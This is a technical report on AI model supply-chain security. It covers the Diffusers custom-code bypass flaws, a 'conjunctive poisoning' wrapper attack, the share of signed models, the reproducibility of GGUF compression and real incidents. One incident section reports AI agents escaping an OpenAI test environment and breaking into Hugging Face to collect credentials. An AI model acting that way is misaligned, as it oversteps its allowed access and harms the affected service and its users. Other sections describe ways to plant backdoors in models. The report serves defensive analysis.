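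Zaban and Shani argue that an attacker who controls a popular repository could repeatedly switch briefly to a harmful version and back until some downloads fell into the gap, without having to time a particular download. A rough calculation suggests that this would work but would probably attract attention. If a repository has 10,000 new downloads a day, or about one every nine seconds, and the gap is 0.3 seconds, each switch would catch a download about 3.5% of the time. Switching once a minute would catch about 50 downloads a day. If the harmful version stayed up for one second each time, about 170 other downloads a day would start during those seconds and fail with a warning about custom code.

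Pinning a commit closes the gap because both requests then return files from the same commit, even if someone uploads new files in between. The library could do this itself by looking up the latest hash once and using it for both requests. An import gate that records the hash before downloading works the same way. But a company that verifies one copy of a model and then lets its servers download the model again by name recreates the flaw, and the gap may last for days.

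Pinning does not stop the related flaws in the same library:

| Flaw | How code got past the check | Does pinning the model's commit stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45804 | The repository changed between the two requests | Yes |
| CVE-2026-44827 | The loader treated a file with a particular name as custom code, but the check did not | No, if the pinned commit contains the file |
| CVE-2026-44513, first variant | The user took custom code from a second repository, but the library looked for it in the first repository's list of files | No, the pin covers only the first repository |
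| CVE-2026-44513, second variant | The user loaded a model from a local folder with custom code from the hub, and the library skipped the check | No |
| CVE-2026-44513, third variant | The local folder itself contained custom code, and the library skipped the check | No |

The first flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and the other two CVE entries have scores of 8.8, partly because those attacks do not depend on timing.

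The third variant of CVE-2026-44513 matters most for an import gate. A company that copies approved models to internal storage may load them from a local folder, and Diffusers skipped its check in that case. A gate that relied on Diffusers to refuse custom code would not have protected the company, so the gate has to check for custom code itself.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws with the release of Diffusers 0.38.0 on 30 April 2026, according to Zaban and Shani, six weeks after they reported the first two. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the new version moves the check from the download function to the function that loads custom code. All custom code must pass through that function, whether it comes from the hub, a mirror or a local folder. The library now checks the code it is about to run, so a change between the two requests no longer bypasses the check.

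Zaban and Shani also found a similar flaw in Transformers. If a user allows custom code, the library should get it from the same commit as the configuration, but in some cases it looks up the latest version again. It prints a warning that recommends pinning a version, but runs the newer code anyway. Someone who reviewed a model's code before allowing it could therefore run code they had never seen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw.

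A signed origin record would stop a thief from using these flaws to insert code into heron-8b, but it would not stop a malicious publisher. For that, Acme would depend on its rule against files that can run code when loaded.

### Changing the files that nobody signed

Most applications surround a model with code, often called a wrapper, that builds a prompt from the user's request, sends it to the model and formats the answer. A metadata file holds the settings. Developers often copy both from a demo or example notebook, even when they get the weights from a publisher they trust.

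Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested an attack that leaves the model itself unchanged. The attacker adds a wrapper and a metadata file to the model and uploads the bundle to a public site. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains digests that match the marker and the wrapper's own text. When the application runs, the wrapper checks both digests and alters the model's answer only if both match, which is why the attack is called "conjunctive". Splitting the trigger between two files makes it harder to find, because a scanner that reads the metadata finds only digests, which look like an ordinary security feature.

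For ethical reasons, the researchers' wrapper only added a conspicuous banner to the answer. They tested it on fifteen open and commercial models, some of which accept images, in 75 combinations of model and configuration. The trigger worked as designed every time. This is not surprising, since the trigger is ordinary program logic that runs after the model has answered, so testing it on more models adds little evidence.

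The researchers also measured how often the altered answer reached the user, with and without four defences. These are the results for the five models in their main comparison, where 1.00 means every time:

| Model | No defence | Metadata inspection | Wrapper scan | Prompt filter | Partial signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
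| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Under partial signing, where the publisher signs items such as the weights or the software container but not the wrapper or the metadata, the attack still succeeded 75% to 82% of the time.

The safest reading of these numbers is that partial signing does not stop this attack, and that the exact percentages mean little. The attacker does not change the weights, so a signature on them should verify and have no effect on the banner. It is unclear why partial signing would reduce the attack's success at all, let alone by 12 to 23 percentage points. Arif and colleagues attribute values below 1.00 to the way applications display and process answers and to filtering by the defences, but a signature check does not filter answers. Also, for all fifteen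 models, the figure for the wrapper scan is exactly 0.02 below the figure for metadata inspection, and separate measurements would normally vary more.

The wrapper added a disclaimer to the answer every time. It reordered recommendations in 17% of cases and sources in 0.5%, mainly because few answers contained a suitable list. On six tests with right and wrong answers, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so users would be unlikely to notice a drop in quality. The researchers also put a demonstration application on Hugging Face and GitHub, and neither site raised a security warning.

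The trigger needs a secret key, which looks unrealistic. The attacker does not publish the key, so somebody has to supply it when the application runs, and an attacker who can change a victim's application settings already has considerable access to the application. A simpler attack without the key would avoid this problem but would be easier to detect.

Arif and colleagues state that signing the whole bundle, including the weights, wrapper and metadata, and verifying it when the model is used prevents the attack by construction. This works if the user has a trusted signature to check against, but in their scenario the attacker publishes the bundle and could sign all of it, so the user also has to check who signed it. They add that publishers on open hubs rarely sign whole bundles.

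The record for heron-8b does not cover a wrapper that an Acme developer copied from a demo, because that file was not part of the model. Acme would have to review the wrapper, sign it together with the model and the settings, and have its servers check all three.

Arif and colleagues also built a program that checks the wrapper against a trusted digest each time the wrapper runs, blocks it if the two differ, and logs the result. The program ignores changes in spacing so that harmless reformatting does not stop the application. Like a signature, this check depends on someone having a clean copy to compare against, which open-source projects do not always provide.

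### How often attackers do this, and how they would adapt

None of these experiments measured how often criminals use the same methods. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of GitHub projects open to attack but did not report that anyone had attacked them. For the Diffusers flaw that depends on timing, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) listed no known exploitation as of 27 November 2026 and estimated a 0.3% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days. In a July assessment included in GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only a proof of concept and judged that attackers could not automate the attack.

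The lack of reports is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A victim of the Diffusers flaw would get a working model and might never look further, and an attacker could remove the harmful version within seconds. Hugging Face is better placed to measure name reuse, because it could count how often a new account took over a deleted author's name and uploaded a model under one of the old author's titles. Some of these cases would be innocent, so the count would give an upper limit on attacks through name reuse.

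The experiments also provide little evidence about what a determined attacker would do when facing a strict gate, because none of the targets had one. Vertex AI and Azure accepted whatever the old name returned, and Arif and colleagues' partial signing left out the two files they attacked. With a gate like Acme's in place, an attacker would probably give up on replacing files and try to get a valid record, perhaps by stealing example-lab's signing credential or slipping a change into its training code before the release. The attacker could also publish a useful model under their own signed identity and wait for companies to trust it, or persuade a tired reviewer to approve an exception.

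Tan and colleagues' planned tests of their promotion gate would not settle this, because they reuse attacks that other people designed without that gate in mind. A better experiment would give a skilled team several weeks to get a harmful model past a working gate and record which route they chose and how long they took.

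## How many public models can be checked today

An import gate can check only the records that publishers supply, and few publishers supply any. Nobody seems to have counted signatures on Hugging Face since 2024. Earlier counts covered signed Git commits, an older method than the signed manifests that example-lab uses.

### Signed commits

A publisher on Hugging Face can register a public key with their account and sign each commit with the matching private key. The site then marks the commit as verified. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Even among the organisations that Hugging Face had verified, only two had a signed commit in any of their repositories.

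*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) counted signatures on individual commits to Hugging Face models. It listed 559,517 models and kept the 128,338 that had at least five commits by the end of 2023 and no access restrictions. These repositories received 2.02 million commits in 2023, and about 1,240 of them were signed, or roughly one in 1,600. Hugging Face marked only 296 of the signatures as valid.

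The researchers could not find out what was wrong with the others because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys and declined their request for access. In a forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, Hugging Face's staff said they had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for it. Unless the publisher shares the key some other way, an import gate cannot check a commit signature and has to rely on the site's mark.

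Meiklejohn and colleagues summarise the two studies as finding that fewer than 2% of models on the hub used commit signing. The measured rates were about a tenth and a thirtieth of that. The 2% figure seems to come from the 2024 study, in a sentence that describes three registries together.

Both counts come from a time when the hub was much smaller. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports 2,942,466 models in a 2026 snapshot, 1.15 million of them created in 2025. The counts also give every model equal weight, although most models get little attention. Of the 1.92 million models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), only 7.7% had any user likes. A count weighted by downloads would be more useful to an importer, but neither study gives one.

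Signing is more common elsewhere. Maven Central, a Java software registry that requires signatures, had them on 97.1% of files in 2023. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion commits in public code repositories. The low rate matters for the source commit in an origin record, because a signature from a known developer would make it harder to pass off a stranger's commit as the publisher's. GitHub also uses its own key to sign commits that people make on its website, so some of the signatures probably don't come from the developer.

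### Publishers that sign whole models

Signatures over a whole model appeared in 2025, and the counts of signed commits would have missed them anyway, because the signature is a separate file. According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and users can download the signature and check it with the standard signing program.

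Users following Nvidia's instructions also download its certificate from the NGC site, so an importer should confirm the certificate through another channel and keep it. One of Nvidia's illustrations shows the badge on a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A signature on that page shows that Nvidia released this copy, but the user has to trust Nvidia that the copy matches Meta's.

IBM followed with Granite 4.0, released on 2 October 2025 (Crouse, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, 2025). Every Granite checkpoint now comes with a `model.sig` file, according to Soule and Bergmann's *IBM Granite 4.0*. However, IBM still labels signing an experimental feature that might change in ways that break existing checks. If a gate fails closed, such a change could block every new Granite model until somebody updates the gate. On 30 October 2025, Cohere announced signatures for all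 its Command models on Hugging Face in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025).

Google's model hub, Kaggle, has tried signing models for its users. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs models automatically at upload, as Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed, and also checks each signature and displays the result. The article calls this an experiment, and Kaggle does not seem to have made it standard since.

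Other publishers may sign without announcing it. Someone could get a current figure for signed models by requesting each repository's file list from the hub and searching for `model.sig`, without downloading any weights. The search would miss signatures with other file names, and they would still have to verify a sample to estimate how many are valid.

None of this gives Acme the record its policy requires. An OpenSSF signature has no field for a commit, so the certificate would have to supply it, but IBM's certificate gives an email address and Nvidia signs with a company certificate. Acme can use the signature to confirm that the Granite files came from IBM unchanged, but not to find out which code produced them. If its gate required a source commit, it would quarantine or block some of the best-documented open models. A practical policy would accept a signed manifest from a listed publisher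 and require the commit only from publishers known to provide it.

For everything else, an importer has only the publisher's unsigned description. *Permissive-Washing* found that 29.6% of models declare which model they derive from and 7.1% declare any training data. *Bill of Materials* generated machine-readable lists of components from the hub's pages, which averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. The model cards, the pages where publishers describe their models, were the weakest part, with about a fifth of the expected information.

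### Developers who pin

An importer can pin an unsigned model to a commit hash to get the same files every time. In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel measured how often developers do this. Among the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub, they found 1,668 that use Hugging Face's libraries. They then used a program to search the code for downloads that request a branch, a tag or no version instead of a commit hash.

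| Result | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97.0% |
| Partly safe | 48 | 2.9% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

Hinds and Kammel did not date the audit, so it is unclear how closely it matches current practice. It also counts repositories, not downloads, so a large project with one unpinned download cannot count as safe even if it pins everything else. Some of the 1,668 repositories are probably libraries whose users choose the model, so the developer has no hash to record. A program that reads only source code may also miss a hash stored in a settings file. Public repositories include many demos, so a company's internal systems may pin more consistently. Even with generous allowances for these limits, consistent pinning was very rare. Hinds, who created Sigstore, and Kammel also wrote Bandit's rule against unpinned downloads, which a company can run on its own code.

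Developers who don't pin a model to a commit hash will often get no warning when its weights change. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models and found 148 naming conventions. About 41% of changes to weight files were not reflected in the version in the model's name or in its documentation. Major updates (such as v1 to v2) involved the same kinds of changes as minor ones. A gate that compared only names and version numbers would therefore miss many legitimate replacements, and an attacker's replacement would look the same.

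### Hub and code repositories out of step

Developers have to keep a model's code repository and its hub repository consistent by hand. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream GitHub repository*, compared the commit histories on both sites for 325 families of language models, which had 904 models on Hugging Face. Models in a family share one GitHub repository.

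They sorted the families into eight patterns by which site became active first, how much the activity overlapped and how frequent it was. The most common pattern, which they call "disperse", accounted for 39.4% of families. In it, the two histories barely overlap, and one repository often becomes inactive while work continues in the other. On average, a change on GitHub took about 16 days to appear on Hugging Face.

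Updates to a model on GitHub may not reach its Hugging Face repository. For example, the developer of cahya/bert-base-indonesian-522M, an Indonesian language model, created its Hugging Face repository on 23 June 2020 and did not update it until 22 September. In July and August, the developer made many commits on GitHub that updated the model's description, corrected names, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. Only a few of these updates ever reached Hugging Face.

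The study compares the timing of similar activity and does not trace individual changes from one site to the other. An update that appears on both sites in the same week may not be the same update, so Ajibode and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the real mismatch.

The main lesson for origin records is that an importer can't work out a model's GitHub commit from its hub commit, or the reverse. Suppose a record for heron-8b gave only the hub commit. Someone inspecting the training code might pick the GitHub commit closest in date, but the two commits are typically weeks apart, so the guess would often be wrong. The repository's name wouldn't identify the right commit either, because a family has almost three models on average.

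A record that gave only the source commit would miss changes made only on Hugging Face. Commits there mostly concern descriptions, data handling and the setup for running the model, and many of them never appear on GitHub. They can affect files that a gate has to check, such as the configuration. The manifest covers these changes as long as the publisher signs again after each one. If example-lab fixes a typo in heron-8b's chat template and forgets to sign the new version, Acme's gate will reject an honest release. Ajibode and colleagues recommend that publishers link the weights on Hugging Face to specific GitHub commits. An origin record makes much the same link and adds a signature.

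### Whether anyone can rebuild a compressed copy

A developer's signature does not cover a copy that someone else compressed, so the most direct check is to compress the signed original again and see whether the result is identical to that copy. A similar check works well for ordinary software. After about a decade of effort, more than 96% of the packages in the Linux distribution Debian come out identical when someone rebuilds them.

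Liu and Tsai tested how far GGUF models are from this. In August 2026 they examined one file from each of their 198 repositories, which were the 200 most downloaded over the previous 30 days minus two without a weight file. They read only the first 8 to 16 MB of each file, where GGUF stores its metadata, along with the repository's file list and model card. A rebuilder needs four things:

- the full-size weights
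- the name and version of the compression program
- the "importance matrix", if the publisher used one, which holds statistics from running the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the settings used to build the program

No repository recorded all four. The full-size weights and the importance matrix were both available for 148 of the 198 (75%), counting weights in the original developer's repository. The number falls to 111 if the GGUF publisher has to supply the full-size weights in the same repository as the GGUF files.

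The count is zero more because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment than because publishers are careless. Publishers could have described their build environment in their model cards, but Liu and Tsai found 19 cards that gave the release of llama.cpp, the usual compression program, and none that gave the compiler or processor type.

### Why the same weights give different bytes

Compression stores weights in small blocks, each with its own scale. Each weight becomes a small whole number, called its code, and multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original weight. The program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error.

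Two computers can disagree about which scale is best because they round differently. The error calculation involves many steps of the form a × b + c. Some processors can round once, at the end, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. For example, the exact product in 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 is 5.6088. With three significant digits, a computer that rounds the product first gets 5.61 and then 0.01, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0088.

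Differences this small matter only when two scales are almost equally good. Suppose one computer picks a scale of 0.100 for a block and another picks 0.101. A weight of 0.352 is 3.52 times the first scale, so the first computer rounds it to 4. It is 3.49 times the second scale, so the other computer rounds it to 3. The files then have different digests although nobody has tampered with either.

Liu and Tsai compressed one model with 1.5 billion weights on an Apple computer and on an ordinary x86 computer, using the same version of llama.cpp. Three of the four formats they tried produced different files on the two computers. The fourth, Q8_0, which does not search for scales, produced identical files. In the popular Q4_K_M format, differences in rounding changed about 0.2% of the weights, and the quality of the two files was practically the same. When they built llama.cpp with a compiler setting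 that forces separate rounding, all four formats matched on both computers. A developer had already proposed making this setting the default, but llama.cpp had not adopted the proposal by September 2026.

### The rebuilding trial

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files that people actually download. They chose four Qwen model repositories, all from the publisher bartowski, who shares the full-size weights, the importance matrix and the llama.cpp release. They rebuilt two files from each repository and compared them with the published versions tensor by tensor (a tensor is one of a model's arrays of weights). The table gives the number of identical tensors.

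| Model and format | Tensors | x86, from the card alone | x86, with the missing settings | Apple, with the missing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
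| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

With the model card alone, only one of the eight files matched completely. The cards left out two settings. One was the rounding behaviour described above, which the x86 computer happened to get right by default for the newer models. The other was the publisher's choice of precision for each tensor. Each Qwen3.5 model was labelled "Q4_K_M", but bartowski had stored dozens of its tensors at a different precision. With both settings, seven of the eight files matched on the x86 computer and five on the Apple one.

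The file that never matched came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the processor of the computer that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations and did not find the publisher's. The two near misses on the Apple computer came from all-zero blocks, which the two processors store differently although the values are equal.

Seven out of eight is encouraging, but all four repositories belong to a publisher who discloses more than most. Liu and Tsai read the recipe from the finished file, which records the precision of each tensor, so the information was public, though not on the card. They compared only the weights. The header of a rebuilt file can contain a folder name from the rebuilder's computer, so the SHA-256 digest of the whole file may differ from the published one even when every weight is the same.

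The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample text, and all 186 entries differed, typically by about one part in 20,000. When they compressed the model with their version, 141 of its 335 tensors came out different. Anyone rebuilding the model therefore needs the publisher's own matrix, and a record should include that matrix's digest.

A file that is nearly identical to the rebuilt one may still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that a reviewer who doesn't know the build environment would have to tolerate changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or around two million in their 1.5-billion-weight model. They also edited the numbers that represent a single word, keeping every change within the range of harmless rounding differences. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". It would have passed a similarity check,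 and only an exact comparison would have caught the change.

### What a signature on the compressed file adds

If a volunteer compresses heron-8b and signs the result, the signature shows who made the file but not that it came from heron-8b. The only way to connect the volunteer's digest to the ones example-lab signed is to compress the original again and compare the results. A volunteer who had added a backdoor could produce an equally valid signature.

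Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of everything that went into it: the digest of the original weights, the recipe, the digest of the importance matrix and the build environment. Others could then repeat the compression and publish signed results in a transparency log, so users would only have to look up whether the rebuilders got the same file. If the settings lead to a single correct output, one honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false claim.

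Rebuilding does not catch every attack. An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap*, shows how attackers can prepare a full-size model that behaves normally until somebody compresses it. Nobody tampers with the compression, so a rebuilder gets exactly the same harmful file. Similarly, a rebuilder can confirm which importance matrix a volunteer used, but not whether the volunteer chose it maliciously.

Acme can avoid most of these problems by compressing the signed weights itself. llama.cpp can do this on an ordinary processor, and Acme can sign the result as its own and keep the settings. It would have to give up or copy the volunteer's hand-tuned recipe and store the full-size weights, but it would not need to trust the volunteer.

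## Real incidents and what an origin check would have reported

Between May and November 2026, attackers put a fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face, hid a trojan in two other models and released malicious software under the names of two trusted publishers. AI agents also broke into Hugging Face itself. Acme's import gate would have stopped some of these attacks and admitted at least one.

### The fake OpenAI model

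In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal information in text, at `openai/privacy-filter` on Hugging Face. By early May somebody had uploaded an imitation at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer found that the imitation's page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The page added one instruction, which told users to start the model by running a batch file or a Python script called `loader.py`.

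The script contained decoy code with fake training output. It then called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which did no verification. The function switched off the security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed without an error message.

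The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. This is good evidence that the likes were fake, but weaker evidence that the downloads were. Nobody has published a count of infected computers. HiddenLayer reported the repository to Hugging Face, which removed it.

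Acme's gate would have found no signed record from a publisher on its list and quarantined the model. If the attackers had signed the files themselves, the signature would have verified, but the signer would not have been OpenAI.

The genuine model might also have been quarantined, since OpenAI may not sign its models. Acme then couldn't have used a missing record to tell which repository was real, and the reviewer would have had to find out another way, such as by following a link from OpenAI's website to the hub. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) names the genuine repository, but only because someone had already discovered the fake one.

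Comparing only the weights could have misled the reviewer, because an attacker can copy a publisher's real weights into a fake repository, and the copied weights' digests will match the originals. The danger in this case came from the added script, so the reviewer would have had to compare the complete list of files.

Pinning would not have helped either. A commit hash fixes the contents of `loader.py`, but the script fetched its command from another site, where the attackers could change it at any time without touching the repository. A pinned copy that seemed harmless in testing could therefore deliver malware later.

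HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, all uploaded on 24 April by an account called `anthfu`. One was named `DeepSeek-V4-Pro`, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The gate would have quarantined these too, if employees had used it. The fake Privacy Filter came with instructions for users to copy the repository to their own computers and run it there, so a company also has to block direct downloads from the hub to laptops.

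### TanStack: a genuine record for malicious files

A strict origin check is much less effective against an attacker who gets inside the publisher's build system. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the two malicious versions of each package appeared a few minutes apart, and the added code stole credentials. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The security company Socket links the attack to a campaign that began on 29 April, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*.

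These were ordinary software packages, not AI models, from npm, the main JavaScript registry. npm attaches signed SLSA provenance to packages built on a supported platform. These records use the same format and signing service as the record for heron-8b, so the attack is a useful test of what such a record can do.

The SLSA project published its own analysis, which describes the attack in three steps:

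1. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran code from strangers' pull requests with the permissions of TanStack's own repository. The attackers opened a pull request from a fork, and the workflow ran their code.
2. That code altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that different workflows shared.
3. The release workflow later loaded the altered files. The attackers' code read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages and sign their records.

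The resulting records accurately named the repository (`TanStack/router`), the workflow (`release.yml`) and the main branch. The attackers didn't need to forge anything, because their code ran inside the workflow that normally makes the records. Acme's gate would have found a valid signature and the expected signer, repository and branch, and admitted the package.

A user who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the malicious one until they updated. They could then have taken the valid record as evidence that the update was safe.

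### Whether a higher build level would have helped

The SLSA project puts npm's built-in provenance at Build L2 because the platform does not isolate builds from one another, though several reports described the malicious packages as having provenance at Build L3, SLSA's highest build level. The project says a platform at L3 would have prevented this attack, because L3 forbids one build from altering a cache that another uses.

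The SLSA project has an interest in showing that its highest level, L3, works, but its argument is sound because the attack depended on a shared cache. The project also acknowledges that SLSA does not cover the workflow setting that let strangers' code run, and that L3 does not make a publisher's source code trustworthy.

An importer could not easily have acted on the difference between the levels. The TanStack records listed GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, but anyone who took this to mean L3 would have been wrong. To reach L3 on GitHub, a project has to use a shared workflow that it did not write. If Acme had required L3, its gate would have rejected TanStack's legitimate releases long before the attack. Acme would then have had to give up the libraries or make an exception for them, and the exception would have let the malicious versions in.

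The SLSA project suggests further controls, which vary in how much they would have helped here and in how well they suit models:

- **Records of code review.** SLSA has a separate format for recording how a commit came about, including whether somebody reviewed it. This helps when attackers change the source code. In TanStack's case the malicious code came from the cache, so the commit on the main branch would probably have passed.
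- **The outcome of the build.** Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, because a test noticed a problem after the packages had gone out. The project estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. Standard checking tools do not look at this.
- **Independent rebuilding.** Somebody who built the packages from the same source on other machines would not have loaded the poisoned cache, and their result would have differed from the published one.

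The second control would be the easiest to add to an import gate. Acme usually imports a model days or weeks after its release, when the build result is already available, so it could refuse anything from a failed run. But this rule would not stop an attacker whose changes pass the tests. Rebuilding is the strongest of the controls for ordinary software but is rarely practical for trained weights.

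The same attack could be used against a model publisher. Suppose example-lab's release workflow loads a conversion program from a poisoned cache. The program could add a hidden instruction to the chat template before the workflow computes the digests. The record would then list the altered template's digest, and all seven files would match the record.

### Red Hat: a record with the wrong branch

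On 1 June 2026, attackers released malicious versions of JavaScript packages from the software company Red Hat. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports 32 affected packages, which are components of the web interface for one of its cloud services. Red Hat found no products that it had built or shipped with the malicious versions, and closed the incident on 17 June.

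The attackers used a compromised GitHub account. Red Hat requires a review for any change to the main branch of the affected code, so the attackers created new branches instead, as BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains. Each branch contained the attackers' own release workflow, which started as soon as they uploaded it. BoostSecurity recovered nine of these branches, which had existed for between 1 and 73 seconds.

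npm accepted the packages because of how it recognises a publisher's workflow. A project tells npm which organisation, repository and workflow file name to expect, and npm compares these with the workflow's identity token. It does not compare the branch. The attackers gave their workflow the same file name as the real one, and npm treated the two as the same. PyPI, the Python registry, uses the same rules. Projects on either registry can also require a GitHub "environment", which can restrict releases to certain branches, but this is optional. BoostSecurity inferred that Red Hat had not required one, because releases from arbitrary branches succeeded.

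The packages had valid SLSA provenance, which included the evidence of the attack. The provenance for version 3.6.1 of `@redhat-cloud-services/types` gave the branch as `oidc-61fff775`, which existed for about a second. npm has deleted the package, but anyone can still find the entry in Sigstore's transparency log.

The table shows what a check of each field would have returned for the two attacks.

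| Check | TanStack | Red Hat (`types` 3.6.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid |
| Repository | `TanStack/router`, as expected | `RedHatInsights/frontend-components`, as expected |
| Workflow file | `release.yml`, as expected | `ci.yaml`, as expected |
| Branch | `main`, as expected | `oidc-61fff775`, unexpected |
| Result under Acme's policy | Admitted | Rejected |

A rule that checked only the workflow's file name would have missed both attacks. A rule that checked the branch would have caught the Red Hat attack, because the attackers had to work outside the protected branch and the platform recorded the branch they used. It would have missed the TanStack attack, because the code ran on the main branch.

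The identity in a Sigstore certificate combines the workflow and the branch, as in `release.yml@refs/heads/main`. If Acme's rule compares the whole identity, it catches the strange branch. Some administrators may accept anything after the @ sign so that new release branches don't cause failures, and their gates would have admitted the packages. Accepting any branch whose name starts with "release" is not much better, because an attacker who can create branches can choose their names.

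A branch rule also depends on how the publisher protects the branch. A project with a single maintainer has nobody else to review changes, so a thief with the maintainer's credentials can upload to the main branch, and the record will look normal. BoostSecurity still sees some value in forcing attackers onto the main branch, where their changes are slower to make and easier to notice. Another npm feature holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the automated releases at Red Hat, but few maintainers are likely to switch it on.

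Later the same day, the attackers used a method that no check on packages would detect. The files they added to existing branches start a hidden program when a developer opens the code in the VS Code editor or in Claude Code, an AI coding agent. This is a risk for anyone who inspects the source commit in an origin record. A reviewer at Acme who suspects a commit should read it on the website or open it on an isolated machine.

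### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI security test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report from November. The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on a Hugging Face machine, collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

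In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face wrote that it had verified its own container images and published packages as clean. For public models, datasets and applications, it wrote only that it had "found no evidence of tampering". This is a weaker statement, and the company did not explain how it had looked for evidence. The statement is probably true, but users of the hub's three million models had to take the company's word for it.

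Independent signatures would have let outsiders check part of this themselves. After the break-in, anyone could have downloaded an IBM Granite model again and verified it against IBM's expected identity, which an intruder at the hub could not have forged. If IBM had released the model before the break-in, the signature's timestamp would have shown an earlier date. Users could have checked both on the day of the announcement, without waiting for the hub's investigation.

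Users of unsigned models had fewer options. Those who had kept an old copy, or its SHA-256 digests, could compare it with the files now on the hub. Those who had pinned a commit hash could download that commit again and check the weights against it. Both methods require a record from before the break-in, so a company that first downloaded a model in late July had to rely on the hub's assurance.

Hugging Face's own marks on signed commits would not have helped, because users would again have had to trust the hub. Signatures based on a publisher's hub login, which Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed, would have been less reassuring than IBM's. The intruders obtained several credentials used by Hugging Face's services, but the company did not say which. If those credentials included the keys used to certify users' identities, the intruders might have been able to sign as any publisher.

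Model signatures don't cover datasets or hosted applications, and so few publishers sign their models that outsiders could have verified only a small part of the hub.

### Planted first and activated later

A model that is harmless when reviewed can still be part of an attack. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the site Malspark, reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Five contained malicious GGUF files, with 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so "victims" in the title is an overstatement. The number of infected computers is unknown.

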